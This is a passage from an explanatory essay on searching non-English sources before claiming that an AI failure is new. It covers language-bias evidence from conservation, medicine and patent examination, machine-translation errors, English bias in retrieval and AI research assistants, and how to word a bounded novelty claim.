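The added studies often covered places and species that the English-language ones did not. Amano and colleagues divided the map into two-degree squares. English-language studies covered 952 squares, and the non-English studies added 238, an increase of 25 percent. They also added 9 amphibian species (a 5 percent increase), 217 bird species (32 percent) and 64 mammal species (9 percent). One Japanese study, for example, tested relocation as a way to protect the endangered Blakiston's fish owl.

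The search took a lot of reading because only about one paper in 340 qualified. In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies were also more likely than English ones to have weak designs. For AI incidents, the equivalent of a weakly designed study would be an unconfirmed newspaper story, so it helps to look for a regulator's decision or a court judgment on the same event.

The searchers read the title and abstract of every paper in the journals they covered instead of using keywords, so they could not miss a study by choosing the wrong term. A reviewer could do the same with a small regulator's full list of decisions. In nearly every language, many of the journals had almost no relevant studies, which suggested that Amano and colleagues had searched far enough to get past the useful ones.

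In medicine, leaving out non-English studies usually changes little. Most of the research on this concerns meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials to estimate how well a treatment works. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* (2002) examined 50 meta-analyses containing 485 English and 115 non-English trials. Removing the non-English trials changed the estimate by less than 5 percent in 29 of the 50. It made the treatment look less beneficial in 16 others and more beneficial in the remaining 5. According to the study, the effect on any single meta-analysis is hard to predict.

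*Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight studies on the effects of excluding publications in other languages. Five of them tested whether the exclusion changed the statistical significance of a result, and it did in 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9 percent). Most of these results lost their significance, but the reviews' conclusions stayed the same.

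The most useful medical study for this purpose is *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025), because it looked at why conclusions changed. It covers 70 reports by a German agency that assesses treatments. Non-English publications were included in 38 of the reports, but removing them changed the conclusions of only 4. The changes affected 13 outcomes, such as pain after surgery. For 12 of the 13, the agency could no longer draw any conclusion because it had no usable data left.

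A search for an earlier case is much more like those 12 outcomes than like a typical meta-analysis. In one of the German reports, six studies compared a laser treatment for enlarged prostates with standard treatment. One was in Chinese and had 16 percent of the weight, and removing it did not change the result. But if the question had been whether anyone had tried the laser before a certain date, that one study might have settled it. A single earlier case is enough to disprove a claim of novelty, no matter how many similar cases in English came later.

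The conservation percentages don't apply directly to AI failures, because an owl lives in a particular region, while a chatbot can leak personal data wherever people use chatbots. Searching in other languages should matter most for systems that are common in only a few countries. Hausner and colleagues similarly advise searching in other languages for medical treatments available only or mainly in one region, such as a German knee-exercise device that is hardly sold abroad.

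### How patent examiners handle other languages

Patent examiners routinely search for earlier cases. The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents only for new inventions. Its *General remarks and definition* explains that anything the public could find out before the filing date counts against an invention's novelty, whatever the language, place or age of the source. A Korean pamphlet from 1950 that describes the invention could in principle block an application filed in Munich today.

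Patent offices have been required to search less widely than this. The rules of the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which covers international applications, list the documents that offices must search. In the rule as it stood in a 2021 copy, xepc.eu's *R.34 PCT Minimum Documentation*, an office could leave out patents in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Spanish that had no generally available English abstract, unless the language was one of its own. The WIPO text that replaced that rule on January 1, 2026, has no such exemption. WIPO's *New PCT Rules Strengthen International Patent Searches* (2026) reports that the new rules also added 19 national collections.

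Under the old rule, a patent office could do everything required of it and still miss a Korean patent showing that an invention was not new. Similarly, an AI failure is new only if it has not happened anywhere before, but a reviewer can vouch only for the places she searched.

The EPO also has a fair way to settle disputes over foreign-language documents. If an applicant disputes a document's relevance and the examiner still thinks the point worth pursuing, the EPO's *Documents in a non-official language* requires the examiner to get a translation of at least the relevant part. If the document still looks relevant, the applicant receives a copy of the translation. Machine translations are allowed, and under the EPO's *Machine translations*, an applicant who objects to one has to show what is wrong with it, for instance by supplying a better translation. A general claim that machine translations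 are unreliable isn't enough.

A referee who rejects a paper because of a Korean news story could do the same and send the author the original passage with a translation. This would help to catch false precedents, since the author has a strong motive to look for differences.

Journal referees can't copy the whole patent search system. A patent office needs at least 100 full-time technical staff to carry out international searches, and patents have filing dates, numbers and subject codes. A regional newspaper's story about a chatbot may have only a date.

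### Machine translation

McGregor and Varela give an example of how badly translation can go wrong. A contributor to AIID pointed Google Lens, an app that translates text in photos, at a book by South Korea's first minister of culture, and the app turned the title into an obscene insult. The title literally means "that, that", which Koreans also say when something is on the tip of the tongue, but "that" is also slang for male genitals. The app had no context showing that the words came from the cover of a serious book, and McGregor and Varela suspect that it was trained on internet chatter.

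Translation errors that read smoothly are more likely to mislead a reviewer than obvious ones. Korean headlines, for example, often mark an unproven claim with the single word 의혹 ("suspicion"), and a translation that drops it presents an allegation as fact.

McGregor and Varela list five safeguards for a database that uses machine translation:

- label machine-translated text
- link to the untranslated original
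- let readers report and correct bad translations
- test how well translation works between two languages before offering it
- build a community of people who can interpret problems and respond to them

A reviewer can do the first two in her search log with almost no effort. She can also test a translation tool on a document whose meaning she already knows, such as a regulator's decision that has an official English version.

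In 2021, Amano and colleagues advised researchers to use machine translation with caution, ideally with a native speaker checking the output, because even a few critical errors could have serious consequences. Machine translation has improved since then and is probably good enough for sorting a hundred search results into "possible" and "irrelevant". When a rejection depends on one article, it is still worth asking a person to read it.

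### Search tools and AI research assistants

Finding the article may be harder than translating it. An AI research assistant typically retrieves a few dozen passages, uses another model (a reranker) to choose the best few, and writes its answer from those. English has an advantage at each stage.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured how far documents rose in the retrieval results after being translated into the language of the question. The retriever generally ranked documents higher when they were in the same language as the question, but English documents scored near the maximum whatever the question's language.

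In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied the next stage with questions in 13 languages. Their system retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages, and a reranker chose five. With one widely used reranker, more than 70 percent of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question, though elsewhere the paper gives a figure of around 60 percent. For a question about who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the reranker filled the top five places with useless passages in the language of the question. It ranked the decisive passage, which was in another language, tenth.

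Wang and colleagues then ranked the passages separately within each language, had a model write an answer from each set, and kept the best answer. The average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 with one model, and from 25.5 to 41.0 for questions in Korean. Part of that gain comes from having several tries and using the correct answer to pick the best one, and a reviewer won't have the correct answer. She can still search one language at a time and read the top results from each.

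The bias continues when the assistant writes its answer. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six models English questions with several relevant documents, then translated only the document the model should cite. Llama 3.3, the largest of the six, picked the right document 85.9 percent of the time when it was in English, 74.1 percent in Chinese and 69.2 percent in Korean. The models sometimes cited irrelevant English documents. Poor translations may explain some of the gap, because Ki and colleagues used Google Translate.

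These experiments used open models that are much weaker than the assistants available in December 2026, so the bias may be smaller now. Ki and colleagues also found that models favor documents in the language of the question, so a reviewer can ask the assistant in Korean for Korean sources, then start again in Japanese for Japanese ones. If she asks only in English and the assistant returns no earlier case, she should log this as an English search that found nothing, even if the answer describes the search as worldwide.

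The European Patent Office machine-translates all its documents into English before software compares their meanings, according to its chief operating officer, Aledo Lopez (epi Information, 2025). Examiners can then search many languages at once, and they still decide which documents are relevant. Aledo Lopez gives no figures for how many relevant documents the system misses. An incident catalog could translate and compare the full text of its reports in a similar way, but this would help only with articles it already holds.

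Amano and colleagues recommend searching for research and law articles in local systems, such as KoreaScience for Korean, J-STAGE for Japanese and CNKI for Chinese, because the big international indexes leave out many non-English journals.

### Cost and gain

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, searches of a catalog with 20 percent coverage found no earlier case for 860 failures, but only 300 of those (35 percent) were new. Suppose reviewers now search local-language records for all 860 with a recall of 70 percent, and so find 392 of the 560 earlier cases that the catalog missed. That leaves 468 failures with no known precedent, of which 300 are new. The probability that such a failure is new has risen from 35 to 64 percent.

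If recall were only 30 percent, the probability of novelty after an empty search would be 43 percent. A reviewer can roughly estimate her recall by searching for cases she already knows, without using their names in the queries. If she finds 7 out of 10, her recall is probably between 40 and 89 percent, and the probability of novelty after an empty search is between 47 and 83 percent. Even these estimates may be too high, because the cases she already knows are likely to be easier to find.

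If each search takes six hours, the 860 searches take 5,160 hours, or about 13 hours for every earlier case found. A second round on the remaining 468, in different languages but with the same recall, would find about 118 more cases at 24 hours each. Each case takes longer to find in the second round because fewer are left.

Spending thirteen hours on the search seems reasonable when a claim to be first is the main reason for publishing a paper. Often it isn't, and then the author can delete the word "first", because a careful description of how a chatbot came to leak addresses is just as useful if another chatbot did it earlier.

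### Wording a claim of novelty

An author who wants to keep the claim can limit it to what the search supports. Readers can't tell from "to our knowledge, the first" whether the author searched for a week or not at all. A better statement describes the failure precisely, gives the dates, names the languages and sources searched, and mentions the closest case found. It should also name obvious languages the author did not search, so that a reader who knows one can see where to look.

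For an invented failure, the statement could read:

Between December 1 and 4, 2026, we looked for earlier cases in which a hotel's booking chatbot canceled one guest's reservation at the request of another guest with the same name. We searched AIID, AIM and AIAAIC in English, and news, regulators' decisions, court judgments and company notices in English, Korean and Japanese. We found no earlier case. The closest was a 2024 report from Osaka in which a clerk, not the chatbot, made the mistake. A native speaker checked the Korean results, and we read the Japanese ones in machine translation. We did not search in Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese. Our queries, including those that returned no results, are in the appendix.
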